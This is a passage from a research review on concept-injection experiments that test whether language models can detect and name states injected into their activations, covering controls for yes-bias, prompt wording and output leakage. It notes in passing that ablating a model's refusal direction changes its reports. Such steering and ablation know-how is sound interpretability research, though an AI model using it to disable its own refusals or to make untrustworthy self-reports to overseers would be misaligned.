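The question about thoughts is also easier than the detection question because an urge to say the word is enough to answer it, as with "love" in Lindsey's thought experiment. The result also depends on the wording, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked models more directly where a concept had come from. On some trials they injected a vector. On "gaslight" trials they injected no vector and instead began the prompt with an instruction telling the model that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B gave few false positives on ordinary control trials and detected a fair share of injections. But when the only answers allowed were "injection" and "no injection", both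 models often classed gaslight trials as injections.

That mistake is understandable with only two possible answers, since something had pushed the model towards the concept. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third answer for manipulation through the prompt. Llama still performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The researchers attribute this to the models detecting that something is unusual, whatever its source. This casts doubt on whether models specifically recognise tampering with their activations. It is weaker evidence against introspection in general because, as they acknowledge, a system could represent the content of its own states without being able to identify where they came from.

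### The circuit behind detection

Macar and colleagues traced how an injected vector changes Gemma's answer. They could do this because anyone can download Gemma and inspect its internals, whereas only researchers who work with Anthropic can inspect Claude's.

The experiment covered 500 concepts, with 100 trials each, at layer 37 of 62 and a strength of 4. Gemma detected 38% of injections on average, with no false positives. Its detection rate varied widely by concept, with 55 concepts detected at least 90% of the time and 63 never detected. It reported "garlic" on every trial and "silk" on none. Gemma's best concepts tended to be concrete and vivid, whereas Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A short list of concepts could therefore easily make one model look better than another.

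The false positive rate of zero also depends on a surface cue few people would have suspected, the trial number in the prompt. Macar and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 10. Some numbers outside that range led the model to report injected thoughts that weren't there, and "Trial 30" reliably produced a report of apples.

To separate the model's ability to name a concept from its willingness to report one, Macar and colleagues prefilled its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish. They call the share of correct completions the forced identification rate. Detection was highest when they injected in the middle layers, while forced identification rose towards the late layers. Late injections act close to the point where the model chooses its next word, so a late injection of "bread" can be expected to make it write "bread".

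Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has an MLP, which computes on one position at a time. When Macar and colleagues replaced the output of the layer 45 MLP with its average output on runs without injection, detection fell from 39% to 24%, the largest drop for any single component. To study the MLPs' computations, they used transcoders, which are separate networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output using many features. Each feature tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text.

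Two groups of features explained most of the behavior. Gate features make the model more likely to answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection, and a large shift in either direction along a concept vector reduces their activity. Evidence carriers are in earlier layers and respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each contributes only a little. Some respond to a particular subject, such as geology when the injected concept is "granite", and others respond to general properties of text, such as exclamations.

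Injecting the concept "bread" adds a vector that activates food-related features at layer 37, along with others not tied to any particular concept. These features feed into evidence carriers in the next layers, and the carriers suppress the gates, especially one in layer 45. This weakens the default "No", so the model can answer "Yes".

Macar and colleagues tested this account with a second intervention, keeping the injection but resetting the leading gate features to their values without it. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced identification fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, so the model could still name a concept that it no longer reported detecting. They also did the reverse, copying gate values from injected runs into runs with ordinary input and no injection. The model then claimed to detect an injected thought on up to 25% of trials.

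Macar and colleagues tested a simple alternative to this account, that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "yes". They took pairs of easily detected concepts and subtracted one concept's vector from the other's in both orders, which gives two exactly opposite vectors. If detection depended on a push along one direction, at most one of the two could increase it, but both did in 23% of 1,000 pairs. A single direction may still contribute, but it can't be the whole mechanism.

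These results make it hard to attribute Gemma's detection reports to the transcript, because the text is the same in both conditions and the change in the answer follows a path that researchers can block. It is less clear how far this counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a state passes a threshold. The rule would detect injections reliably, but nobody would say that it represents its own states. Gemma's circuit is more elaborate because it combines evidence along many directions, but evidence that something has changed is still different from a representation of what was injected, such as a thought about bread.

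The circuit appears to develop after the initial training. In the base version of Gemma, the gate pattern was much weaker, and the model claimed an injected thought on about 42% of control trials and about 40% of injected ones, so its answers didn't show whether a thought had been injected. Among the published training stages of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, useful detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training only on good answers didn't produce it.

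Later training can also hide the ability. Earlier research had identified a direction in activation space that drives refusals. When Macar and colleagues removed this direction from Gemma, detection at an injection strength of 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that models learning to refuse requests also learn to deny having thoughts. If so, a "no" may reflect a habit of denial and be weak evidence of whether the state was available for report.

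Training one fixed vector and adding it to the model on every trial, with or without an injection, produced a larger gain. On 100 concepts that the training hadn't used, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, still with no false positives. Because the added vector is always the same, it carries no information about which concept was injected or whether one was, so it must have made mechanisms already in the model more likely to produce a report.

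### Training models to detect injections

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect and name injected concepts. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. Before training, the models detected between 0% and 8% of injections. Afterwards, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% and named the concept in 71.2% of trials. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None gave a false positive on trials without an injection.

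A short calculation suggests why the task is learnable. Suppose that, for prompts similar to $x$, the residual stream at the injection point varies around a mean $\mu(x)$ with covariance $\Sigma$, following a normal distribution. If the possible injection $v$ is known, the best detector computes

$$s = v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(h' - \mu(x)\big)$$

and answers "yes" when $s$ is above some threshold. In words, it subtracts what is normal for this text, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and measures how far the remainder points along $v$. Its reliability depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

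$$\text{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

An injection is therefore easier to detect if it is strong or points in a direction in which activations rarely vary. For a fixed false positive rate, detection should rise steeply once the ratio of the injection's strength to the usual variation in that direction passes a certain level. In a trained Gemma 2 9B, detection rose from 0% at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

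Detection is difficult because the formula requires $\mu(x)$, the activations to expect from this particular text. A model that reports injections correctly across different prompts must somehow estimate what its state would have been without the injection. Lindsey makes the same point about Claude and concludes that detection must involve more than comparing activations with one fixed baseline.

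The trained models had learned to recognise a particular family of directions and did not report disturbances in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built vectors for the same concepts using other methods and gave them all the same length. When a method produced vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, the model detected up to 96% of them. When the vectors pointed elsewhere, as with the common method of principal component analysis, detection fell to about 1%.

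As in the untrained Gemma, many concepts end up producing one kind of signal. In Gemma 2 9B, Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the changes caused by different concepts gradually rotated towards a shared direction over the layers after the injection. When they skipped those layers and added the rotated version of a vector near the end of the network, the probability of a detection report rose to 0.50, the same as after a normal injection. Adding the original vector there gave 0.33, and random noise gave 0.31.

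Text still influenced the trained models. When the context suggested one concept while the researchers injected another, Gemma 2 9B correctly named the injected concept in 70% of trials. A model that can detect an injection also can't necessarily correct for it. In five models that Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested on factual questions, injecting a vector for a wrong answer made the model give that answer more often after the training than before, by 4 to 25 percentage points.

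These results show that transformers can learn to report injections, but not what reports depend on in a model without this training, because the training may have created a new detector. Singh and colleagues left out fine-tuned models for this reason. The fixed vector in Gemma is stronger evidence that the ability already existed, because it could change the model much less than fine-tuning could.

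### How far an injected state resembles an ordinary one

Lindsey lists the unfamiliarity of injected vectors as a limitation, and it could distort the results in either direction. Injection may disrupt a model so badly that it can't report states it would otherwise describe correctly. Or it may create a disturbance so conspicuous that the model detects it without any access to its ordinary states.

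The strengths that work best give some support to the second worry. Gemma's best results came at a strength of 4, which means adding four times the difference that "Tell me about bread" makes, at every position from the question onwards. If the model briefly represented bread while reading about a painting, the trace would probably be far weaker. At a strength of 2, still double the natural difference, the unmodified Gemma detected only about one injection in ten.

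Ordinary states also fit their context. When a user asks for a bread recipe, the text should produce a representation of bread, so a mechanism that detects departures from the expected state would detect nothing. That mechanism could work perfectly on injections and still play no part when the model says "I was thinking about bread" during a conversation about baking. The injected-thoughts experiment tests whether a model can report that a thought is out of place, but most of the self-reports people care about concern thoughts that fit their context.

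The gaslight trials offer a partial answer. The instruction to be obsessed with a concept produces an unusual state by ordinary means, and models reported that state too, which suggests that the reports aren't limited to artificial vectors. But the instruction is also in the prompt, so a report of an injected thought could follow either the state that the instruction caused or the instruction itself. Injection was supposed to remove this ambiguity.

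Injection is still informative despite these limits. H.M.'s surgery also left his brain in an unnatural condition, and psychologists still learned about memory from his case. If changing a model's activations alters its self-report while the text stays the same, there must be a route from that state to the report. We don't yet know whether everyday self-reports use the same route. Lindsey recommends studying introspective behaviour that arises naturally, such as a model's tendency to disown a word that someone else has put in its turn. However, his test of that behaviour also relies on an injection before the prefilled word.

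## Ruling out yes-bias, question wording and the model's own output

A model could correctly say "yes" after an injection of "bread" and "no" without one just because the injection makes "yes" more likely whatever the question is, or because it pushes the model towards any reply that lets it mention bread. Each explanation also predicts how the model should respond to some other prompt, so researchers can test them by keeping the injection and changing the question.

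### A general push towards "yes"

Lindsey injected his concept vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". If the vectors made the model more likely to say "yes" in general, or less sure of itself, it should have got some of these questions wrong. The rate of "yes" answers didn't rise. At very high strengths the replies became incoherent, but this didn't happen at strength 2, where he had found that the model could detect injected concepts.

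In *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection* (which has also appeared as *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*), Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used a longer list of 20 questions. They tested two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with the ten concepts that each model had detected most often. They ran 750 trials per question on each model, spread over 15 layers and five injection strengths. Under injection, Qwen said that humans can breathe underwater without equipment in 0.4% of trials, and Llama never did. For questions that a model answered "no" without injection, the rate of "yes" answers under injection was below 3%, with one clear exception per model. Qwen said it had a special interest in fruits in 22.7% of trials, and Llama said that snakes have eyelids in 11.2%.

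Critics object that counting "yes" answers is too crude. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If $\Delta$ is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and the model has to choose between the two, then

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The same change in $\Delta$ can therefore have a large effect on one question and almost none on another.

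Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured this difference in Llama 3.1 8B, which is about one fiftieth the size of the Llama above. They showed it a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", injected a concept over the sentence, and asked whether it had detected an injected thought there. Without injection, $\Delta$ was −3.96, a clear "no". The strongest injection at the first layer raised $\Delta$ by 3.19. If they had adjusted for the model's usual preference for "no", they would have scored this as 97.3% accuracy.

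They then asked factual questions, such as ones about breathing underwater, under the same injections, and $\Delta$ rose by 3.22 at that setting. Over all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 logits on average. The apparent detection was entirely a shift that also affected the factual questions.

A researcher who only counted "yes" and "no" answers could easily have missed this. A rise of 3.19 from −3.96 takes the probability of "yes" from about 2% to 32%. If the factual question had started at −10 (an invented figure), a rise of 3.22 would have taken its probability of "yes" only from 0.005% to 0.1%. The control would then have shown no apparent yes-bias, although the injection had raised both logit differences by about the same amount. The forum post *Introspection or confusion?* reports a real case in a 22-billion-parameter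 Mistral model. At intermediate strengths, the model said "yes" to an injected thought and "no" to "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", but the logit differences for the two questions rose together.

*Latent Introspection* shows how much the choice of control question matters. Injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with an obvious answer. It changed the probability by up to 25.8 points on confusing questions, which have a definite answer that the model often gets wrong. The largest change on questions about injection was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the probability changed more on the confusing questions than on the questions about injection.

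"Yes-bias" may also be the wrong name for the effect. Another forum post, *Introspection or entropy?*, reports tests on 14 open models in which injection tended to shrink large logit differences in either direction, moving a confident "yes" towards "no" as well as a confident "no" towards "yes". The tests included reversed questions to tell this apart from a plain bias, such as whether the Earth is round (instead of whether it is flat) and whether the trial was a control. The averages varied a lot from model to model, but a question's starting logit difference largely predicted which way that difference moved.

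On average across the 14 models, the injection question moved towards "yes" no more than the factual questions did. The mean difference was 0.013 logits, with a confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. Individual models varied widely, from +4.14 logits in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to −2.83 in a 32-billion-parameter one. Because the starting point matters so much, part of this variation could come from how confident each model was to begin with.

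A general push towards "yes" therefore explains some positive results in small models. It explains much less in the two large ones, where Lederman and Mahowald analysed token probabilities and found that injection mostly favoured "no" on the control questions. Anyone running this control should record logits as well as answers, and include some factual questions that the model answers, before injection, with about the same confidence as the detection question.

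Experimenters can also avoid yes-or-no answers altogether. Hahami and colleagues showed the same small Llama ten numbered sentences, injected a concept over one of them, and asked which sentence had the injected thought. They moved the injection through all ten positions, so a preference for a particular number couldn't raise its accuracy. With injection at layer 2, the model was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. In a second task, they injected the same concept over two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths. Accuracy reached 83%, against 50% for guessing.

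Both abilities disappeared when the injection came later than about layer 10. Still, a model whose yes-or-no answers contained no information about the injection could identify the sentence where it was made. This is good evidence that the altered state affected the answer. It doesn't show that the model represents the alteration as a thought, because later positions might just attend more to the altered sentence, which could be enough to make that sentence's number the most likely answer.

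### Questions that invite a "yes"

Questions about penguins and spiders are very different from the injection prompt, in which a researcher says he can alter the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. An injection might not change the model's answers about penguins but still make it more likely to accept an account like the researcher's.

Lederman and Mahowald kept the prompt's story but replaced the claim the model was asked about with false ones. In one version, the researcher says he can alter whether the model has hands it can feel, promises to do so on 50% of trials, and then asks whether it has hands right now. With concepts injected at layers 20 to 30, the model became more likely to affirm such false claims. Another version asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Without injection, Qwen always answered "no". With injection, its rate of "yes"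 answers peaked at 12% to 16% at layer 30 and declined at later layers.

That peak is far above the rates for most of the 20 unrelated questions, so the wording matters. But it is well below the rates for injected thoughts, which were about 30% to 60% in Qwen at strengths 5 and 6. Lederman and Mahowald took this difference as a sign that the detection reports were at least partly real, since Qwen said yes more often to something the researcher can actually do than to something impossible.

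That interpretation may be wrong, because a yes-bias that grows with a claim's plausibility would produce the same order. Qwen has presumably seen much more text about researchers altering neural networks than about presidents altering cows. If the bias is stronger for believable claims, subtracting the rate for the cow question from the detection rate would give the wrong answer. A fairer control would be a false claim about as believable as an injected thought.

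Wording can also raise the false positive rate. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model said "yes" in 20% of trials without injection and 42% with it. Only two of the 50 replies under injection suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compares seven prompt wordings in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. One told the model that injections would occur on only 20% of trials and that it should be conservative. Both models still detected some injections and gave no false positives, which is hard to explain if they were just agreeing with a suggestion. Describing injections as "strong associations" or leaving out the explanation led to more false positives and fewer detections. A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in Qwen.

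The format of the conversation also affected Gemma's reports. Its false positive rate stayed at zero when the researchers swapped the speakers' roles or removed the role labels, although it detected fewer injections. When they rewrote the exchange as a dialogue between Alice and Bob, or asked for a scene in which an AI describes its internal state, it reported injections that hadn't happened. Researchers therefore can't assume that a false positive rate measured with one prompt will hold for another.

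### A pull towards naming the concept

Injecting "bread" into a model makes it more likely to talk about bread, and with the usual prompt, only a "yes" answer leads naturally to naming a concept. The model could therefore answer "yes" because that is the easiest way to mention bread, without having detected anything about its internal state.

Lindsey tested this by changing the last line of the prompt to ask Opus 4.1 to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then mention "bread" whether or not it reported an injection. It still reported injections in 9 of 50 trials (18%), close to the rate of about 20% with the original wording. This result is compatible with a true rate of roughly 10% to 31%, so the pull toward mentioning the concept might contribute a little, but it can't account for most of the reports.

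Macar and colleagues repeated this control and added a stricter one, in which they told the model it would be rewarded for detection and penalized for mentioning any concept. This should have discouraged a model from saying "yes" just to talk about bread. Detection rates stayed moderate under both prompts, with no false positives.

The pull influences which word the model names much more. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) measures this directly in models that take images as well as text. Under injection, the prompt asked for the main object in the picture and the first word that came to mind, without mentioning thoughts. The injected concept appeared in 3.3% of 150 replies. Correct naming was more common when the prompt asked about injected thoughts instead, but among the models that followed the word-association prompt, this was true only of Gemma 3 27B, so for the others the right word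 was no evidence of anything beyond the pull.

### Disturbance of any kind

Lindsey injected vectors that pointed in random directions to test whether any sufficiently large disturbance would make a model report a thought, regardless of the vector's content. They had no effect until he made them as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength that worked well for concepts. Even then, Opus 4.1 reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.

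The comparison with 20% probably understates the gap, because a concept trial counted as a success only if the model also named the right concept. Random-vector trials required only detection, since a random vector has no right name. It would be fairer to compare detection rates alone, and the detection rate for concepts must be at least as high as their success rate.

*Latent Introspection* similarly reports that random noise of the same length as the concept vector barely changes the probability of "yes". However, Ferrara points out that two vectors of the same length may not disrupt the model equally. A random vector may leave the later layers working almost normally, while a concept vector of the same length changes much of what they compute. A better control would use random vectors that alter the model's output on ordinary text as much as the concept vectors do.

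Lindsey also injected concept vectors with their signs reversed. Subtracting the bread vector doesn't produce the opposite of bread or any other obvious meaning, but at strength 4, reversed vectors were detected about as often as ordinary ones. The concepts Opus 4.1 named in response, such as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", had no discernible pattern. Gemma also detected both of two exactly opposite vectors. So neither the size of the injection alone nor the meaning of the concept explains detection. The models seem to be sensitive to certain directions, whether the vector is added or subtracted.

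Under strict controls, a model may show no sign of reporting a state that influences it. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injected pain states that changed a model's behaviour. The states could still be read from the model's activations at the point where it formed its answer, and the model could be trained to name them without error. Without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than the matched controls, except in one case, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points.

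### Words the model has already written

Lindsey required the model to claim detection before naming the concept, but this rule is a weaker safeguard for identification than for detection. Once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, it has to name something, and if the injection is still running, the injected concept, such as "bread", is a more likely choice. *Introspection or entropy?* calls this concept leakage.

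Researchers can prevent leakage by stopping the injection at the end of the prompt. Singh and colleagues did this for most of their models because injecting into the reply made it unintelligible. Stopping there did not reduce detection, since the model gave its verdict in the first token, before its context contained any of its own output. With Gemma, they had to continue the injection through the reply because injecting into the prompt alone had no visible effect, even on a neutral request.

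When Lederman and Mahowald tested Qwen and stopped the injection early, correct naming fell but detection hardly changed, which leakage would explain. Naming fell most at the middle and late layers, where it had been most successful. The cause of the "yes" is therefore already present when the reply begins, while much of the success at naming depends on continuing the injection as the model writes.

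### Detecting that something happened without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald expanded Lindsey's 50 concepts to 821 by adding common nouns such as "ability" and "wizard". The main experiment included 61,575 injected trials on Qwen and 26,272 on Llama. Both models reported many of the injections, and neither reported an injection when there was none.

The models named the injected concept correctly much less often than they detected an injection. Qwen's detection rates were 30% to 60%, but it identified only 10.5% of concepts with injection at layer 65, near the depth where it did best. Llama identified 4.5% at layer 50. These figures are generous, because the grading model was told to be very lenient and to accept "weather" for "lightning".

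The detection rates also need caution. They exclude incoherent replies, and for Llama the researchers kept strengths at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent at some layers. The researchers also kept only strengths at which detection reached at least 25% at some layer. A high rate at a late layer can therefore come from a small and unusual subset of the trials.

Qwen named a specific but incorrect concept 4,733 times, and 3,542 of those guesses (74.8%) were "apple". "Dog" came second with 6%. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. One of Lindsey's Claude variants that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests most often chose "apple" and "elephant" when it reported thoughts that nobody had injected. "Apple" may just be Qwen's default, since the model gives it a 97% probability when asked to name a word.

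Qwen's other wrong guesses also look like defaults. After Lederman and Mahowald removed the "apple" guesses, the remaining 918 wrong guesses were still more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. They argue that a model with access to the content of an injection should make mistakes related to that content, such as "cake" for "bread", and that these models don't.

The grading partly explains that pattern. If the grader accepts any related word as correct, it will have counted "cake" as a success, and only unrelated guesses can be wrong. But a slightly different version of the argument still holds, because even with every near miss counted as correct, the models were usually wrong, and their wrong answers were mostly the same few words whatever the injection was.

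Lederman and Mahowald ran four more repetitions of each concept in Qwen, at layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, and counted the words the model wrote before it named a concept. "Apple" and the other wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct guesses came after about 15 words with injection at layer 20 and about 43 with injection at layer 35. This delay is further evidence that the model had not identified the concept when it answered "yes", since there would otherwise be no obvious reason for it. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model writes "apple" unless the injection, which continues throughout the reply, eventually pushes it towards the right word.

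The correct answers were also unstable. Qwen named the concept consistently in nine of the 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength. A weak, noisy signal about content could also produce inconsistent answers, so this result alone isn't conclusive. The "apple" answers are harder to explain that way.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects something unusual in its processing but has no reliable access to what it is, and then supplies a concept by other means. Their priming experiment, in which they put the concept word into the model's turn, is consistent with this account. They compare the account to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people notice that something has happened in their minds and make up a plausible story about what it was.

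*Introspection or entropy?* reaches a similar result with a mismatch test. The paper asked models whether they had detected a thought about oceans, and injected either "oceans" or a very different concept, such as "masquerades". A model that could identify the injected concept should have moved towards "yes" mainly when that concept matched the question. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference between matched and mismatched concepts.

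Researchers disagree about whether this kind of detection counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues object that in the usual design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a correct "yes" can't show which of the two the model is reporting. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* argues that noticing an internally caused change does count as introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change, doesn't pass through the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. Both sides can accept that a model may be right that something was injected and wrong about what it was, so a "yes" is not evidence that the description after it is accurate.

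### Asking about another model

Lederman and Mahowald discuss another rival explanation at length, which they call probability matching, and they changed their minds about it. Injecting "bread" makes a model assign a higher probability to text about bread. When it then reads a transcript in which it has answered "Ok.", that answer may seem improbable. The model could infer from the odd text that someone has tampered with its internal state, much as a person who sees the room spinning can infer that they are drunk. The injection would cause the report, but only by changing how the model reads the prompt.

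To test this, they used a third-person condition, in which the prompt quoted a conversation between a researcher and another AI model up to the question about injected thoughts, then asked the injected model whether it believed that a thought had been injected into the other model. The other model was fictional and had said only "Ok." If the injected model was judging how odd the text looked, it should report an injection equally often in both conditions. The claim about the other model was also false but about as believable as the original claim, unlike the claims in the questions about hands and cows.

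Injected models often said that the other model had been tampered with, but uninjected models never did. When Qwen was injected at late layers, around 65 to 75, these false reports rose steeply with strength and, at the highest strengths, outnumbered its reports of an injection in itself. Detection reports from those layers are therefore poor evidence of introspection. But with injection at an early layer (layer 25, strength 6), Qwen reported an injection in itself 51 percentage points more often than in the other model. Llama's largest gap was 15 points, at layer 40.

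The first version of the paper presented this gap as evidence of direct access, meaning that the models could detect the injection without relying on the oddness of the text. It also used the priming experiment to argue against another explanation, that models might just be more reluctant to attribute strange states to others than to themselves.

However, the two prompts differed in format as well as in whom they asked about. The first-person prompt was a live exchange that ended with a short question, while the third-person prompt was a single long message containing a quoted conversation. Lederman and Mahowald therefore wrote long first-person prompts that presented the same quoted conversation as one between a researcher and "yourself", and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into the model. One of them told Qwen to answer from its "current internals". At early layers,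 all of them produced about as few reports as the third-person prompt had, so asking Qwen about itself no longer made much difference once the prompt was long.

They then shortened the third-person prompt. The new version addressed two models by name, Qwen and "Chat", gave Chat its own role in the conversation, and asked Qwen whether it detected an injected thought in Chat. Qwen reported injections in Chat far more often than with the long prompt, but still often significantly less than in itself. The grid below shows the results for early layers.

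| Qwen's reports of an injection | In itself | In another model |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | many | fewer, but far more than with the long prompt |
| Long prompt with a quoted conversation | few | few |

The original comparison used only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so its gap combined the effect of asking about another model with the effect of a longer prompt. Comparing a bland transcript without an injection to a suggestive transcript with one has the same problem. The remaining gap in the top row supports direct access, but Lederman and Mahowald write that they had lost confidence in their earlier reading because the results were so sensitive to the prompt and the extra role was so unfamiliar to the model. The claim that detection is content-agnostic doesn't depend on that reading.

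A control prompt should match the original in length, number of turns, the form of the final question, and whether the conversation is quoted or takes place in real turns. If an exact match is impossible, the researcher can run all four combinations of format and question. The injection has to match too, because in a longer prompt it may cover more tokens or lie further from the answer, and either could change the rate of reports.

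Lederman and Mahowald's follow-up shows that the long format lowers detection, but it doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quotation, because their long first-person prompts had both. Adding a few paragraphs of irrelevant text to the live first-person prompt would help separate them. If detection fell just as far, length would be responsible. If detection stayed high, the more likely cause of the drop in the long format would be that the model was reading about the experiment as a past conversation instead of taking part in it.

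## Changing the text while the state stays the same

Concept injection changes a model's activations without changing the transcript. The reverse cannot be done as cleanly, because each new token adds activations at its own position and affects those at every later position. For example, adding "bread" to a transcript also makes the model represent bread. At most, a researcher can hold fixed the one feature that the self-report is supposed to describe and let the rest of the activations change.

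### Ways to hold the reported feature fixed

The easiest way to do this is to ask about a setting that the text can't alter, such as the sampling temperature or whether a researcher is injecting a vector into the model's activations. But the setting isn't an internal state. The model may have no access to it except through the text, or its effect on the activations may depend on the text. For example, if a researcher injects the same bread vector while a model reads a recipe and again while it reads a tax form, the model probably represents bread more strongly while reading the recipe.

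Another way is to measure the state with a probe and compare reports only where the probe's reading is the same under both texts. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) show how hard that is in *Don't Ask*. They studied eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, in 100 ten-turn conversations each. For each model, they built probes for four states, such as happy versus sad, by comparing its activations when it was told to act one way or the other. At each turn, they asked the model to rate its state from 0 to 9, then deleted the question before continuing.

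The question itself changed what the probes measured. The reading at the start of the model's answer differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from the reading at the start of its next ordinary reply. Asking about the length of the previous response, without mentioning feelings, moved the reading just as far. The ratings were also more closely related to the reading after the question than to the one before it. Where the relation was positive and statistically significant, the reading before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, and the reading after it explained 13.6%.

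A researcher who adds even a neutral question therefore can't assume that the state is unchanged, and has to take another probe reading where the answer begins. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that this reading may partly pick up the number the model is about to give, because it comes from the same computation that produces the rating. Two matching readings also show only that the activations agree along one direction at one layer.

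A probe's reading may also be predictable from the text. Ji-An and colleagues showed a model sentences about everyday actions, each with a label computed from the model's own activations, and then had it predict the labels of new sentences. But the labels largely tracked whether the action was wrong, which is clear from the sentence. Singh and colleagues trained a new probe on randomly shuffled answers, so its labels no longer matched what the sentences meant. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the more common label. Shuffling removes the cue in the text, but it may also make the labels harder to learn from a few examples, so failing to predict them doesn't prove that a model lacks access to its activations.

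The remaining method is to let the text change the feature and then patch the old value back. If $u$ is the concept vector scaled to length 1, $h_{\text{old}}$ the activations under the original text and $h_{\text{new}}$ those under the new one, the patch is

$$h' = h_{\text{new}} + \big[(h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}})\cdot u\big]\,u.$$

If the reading along the bread direction was 3 under the old text and 5 under the new one, the patch subtracts 2 along that direction and changes nothing else. But the new word can still affect the answer through earlier layers and other directions, and later layers can rebuild the feature from them. The patched activations may also be a combination that no text would produce, a familiar objection to injection.

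### Sampling temperature and the wording of the request

Temperature is the clearest case of a setting that the text can't alter. Software divides each token's logit $z_i$ by the temperature $T$ before turning the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 55 times as likely to be sampled at a temperature of 0.5, but only 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 2. Higher temperatures therefore produce more unusual text.

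Comsa and Shanahan asked Gemini to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its own temperature was high or low. Its answers matched the real settings. Song and colleagues suspected that the model was only judging how creative the sentence was, so they varied the requested style and the temperature independently.

They asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) for a factual sentence, a crazy sentence or just a sentence, about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They made each of the nine requests three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2, which gave 567 replies per model. Each reply was supposed to end with the word HIGH or LOW.

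All four models nearly always answered HIGH after a request for a crazy sentence and LOW after a request for a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. The sentence's topic had a smaller effect. Three of the models answered HIGH more often when the sentence was about unicorns or murlocs than when it was about elephants.

When the models judged each other's sentences as well as their own, Song and colleagues used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. Even with settings this far apart, accuracy was no better than chance in any comparison.

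These reports clearly followed the text, but temperature is an unusual test case because it affects sampling only after the network has computed its logits. For the same tokens, the activations are the same at every temperature. The models therefore had no separate internal state that could reveal the temperature, and could infer it only from its effect on their choice of words.

A model could in principle infer the temperature from those traces. If a sentence contains several tokens that the model itself considered unlikely, the temperature was probably high, and the model's own predictions are better evidence of this than another model's. The model would also have to allow for the request, since a crazy sentence isn't surprising when someone has asked for one. Nothing in the results suggests that the models used their own predictions this way or allowed for the request. The experiment is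 good evidence that models will judge a hidden setting by style alone, but much weaker evidence about reports of states that are present in their activations.

### A visible clue next to an injection

In their priming experiment, Lederman and Mahowald kept the injection fixed and replaced the model's "Ok." with the name of the injected concept, such as "Bread." They injected the concept from just before the question onwards. The table shows how often Qwen claimed to detect a thought with injection at layer 75, where the replacement made the largest difference.

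| Qwen's claims of an injected thought | "Ok." | Concept word |
|---|---|---|
| No injection | 0% | 0% |
| Injection at layer 75 | 22.7% | 34.1% |

Using the formulas for the four-condition design, the effect of state is 28.4 percentage points, the effect of text is 5.7 and the interaction is 11.4. The word made no measurable difference without an injection, so a model that was only judging how odd its own transcript looked wouldn't have produced these results.

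However, the zeros don't show that the word has no effect on its own. The control with "Ok." had no false positives in 30 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. On injected trials, the word added about 0.57 to the log-odds. If Qwen's true false positive rate were 0.5%, the same increase would raise it to only 0.9%, too small a change to detect in an experiment of this size.

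Layer 75 is also one of the late layers at which an injected Qwen often claimed that another model had been tampered with, so some of the 22.7% may not be detection. At layer 85, the word lowered detection from 3.6% to 1.6%.

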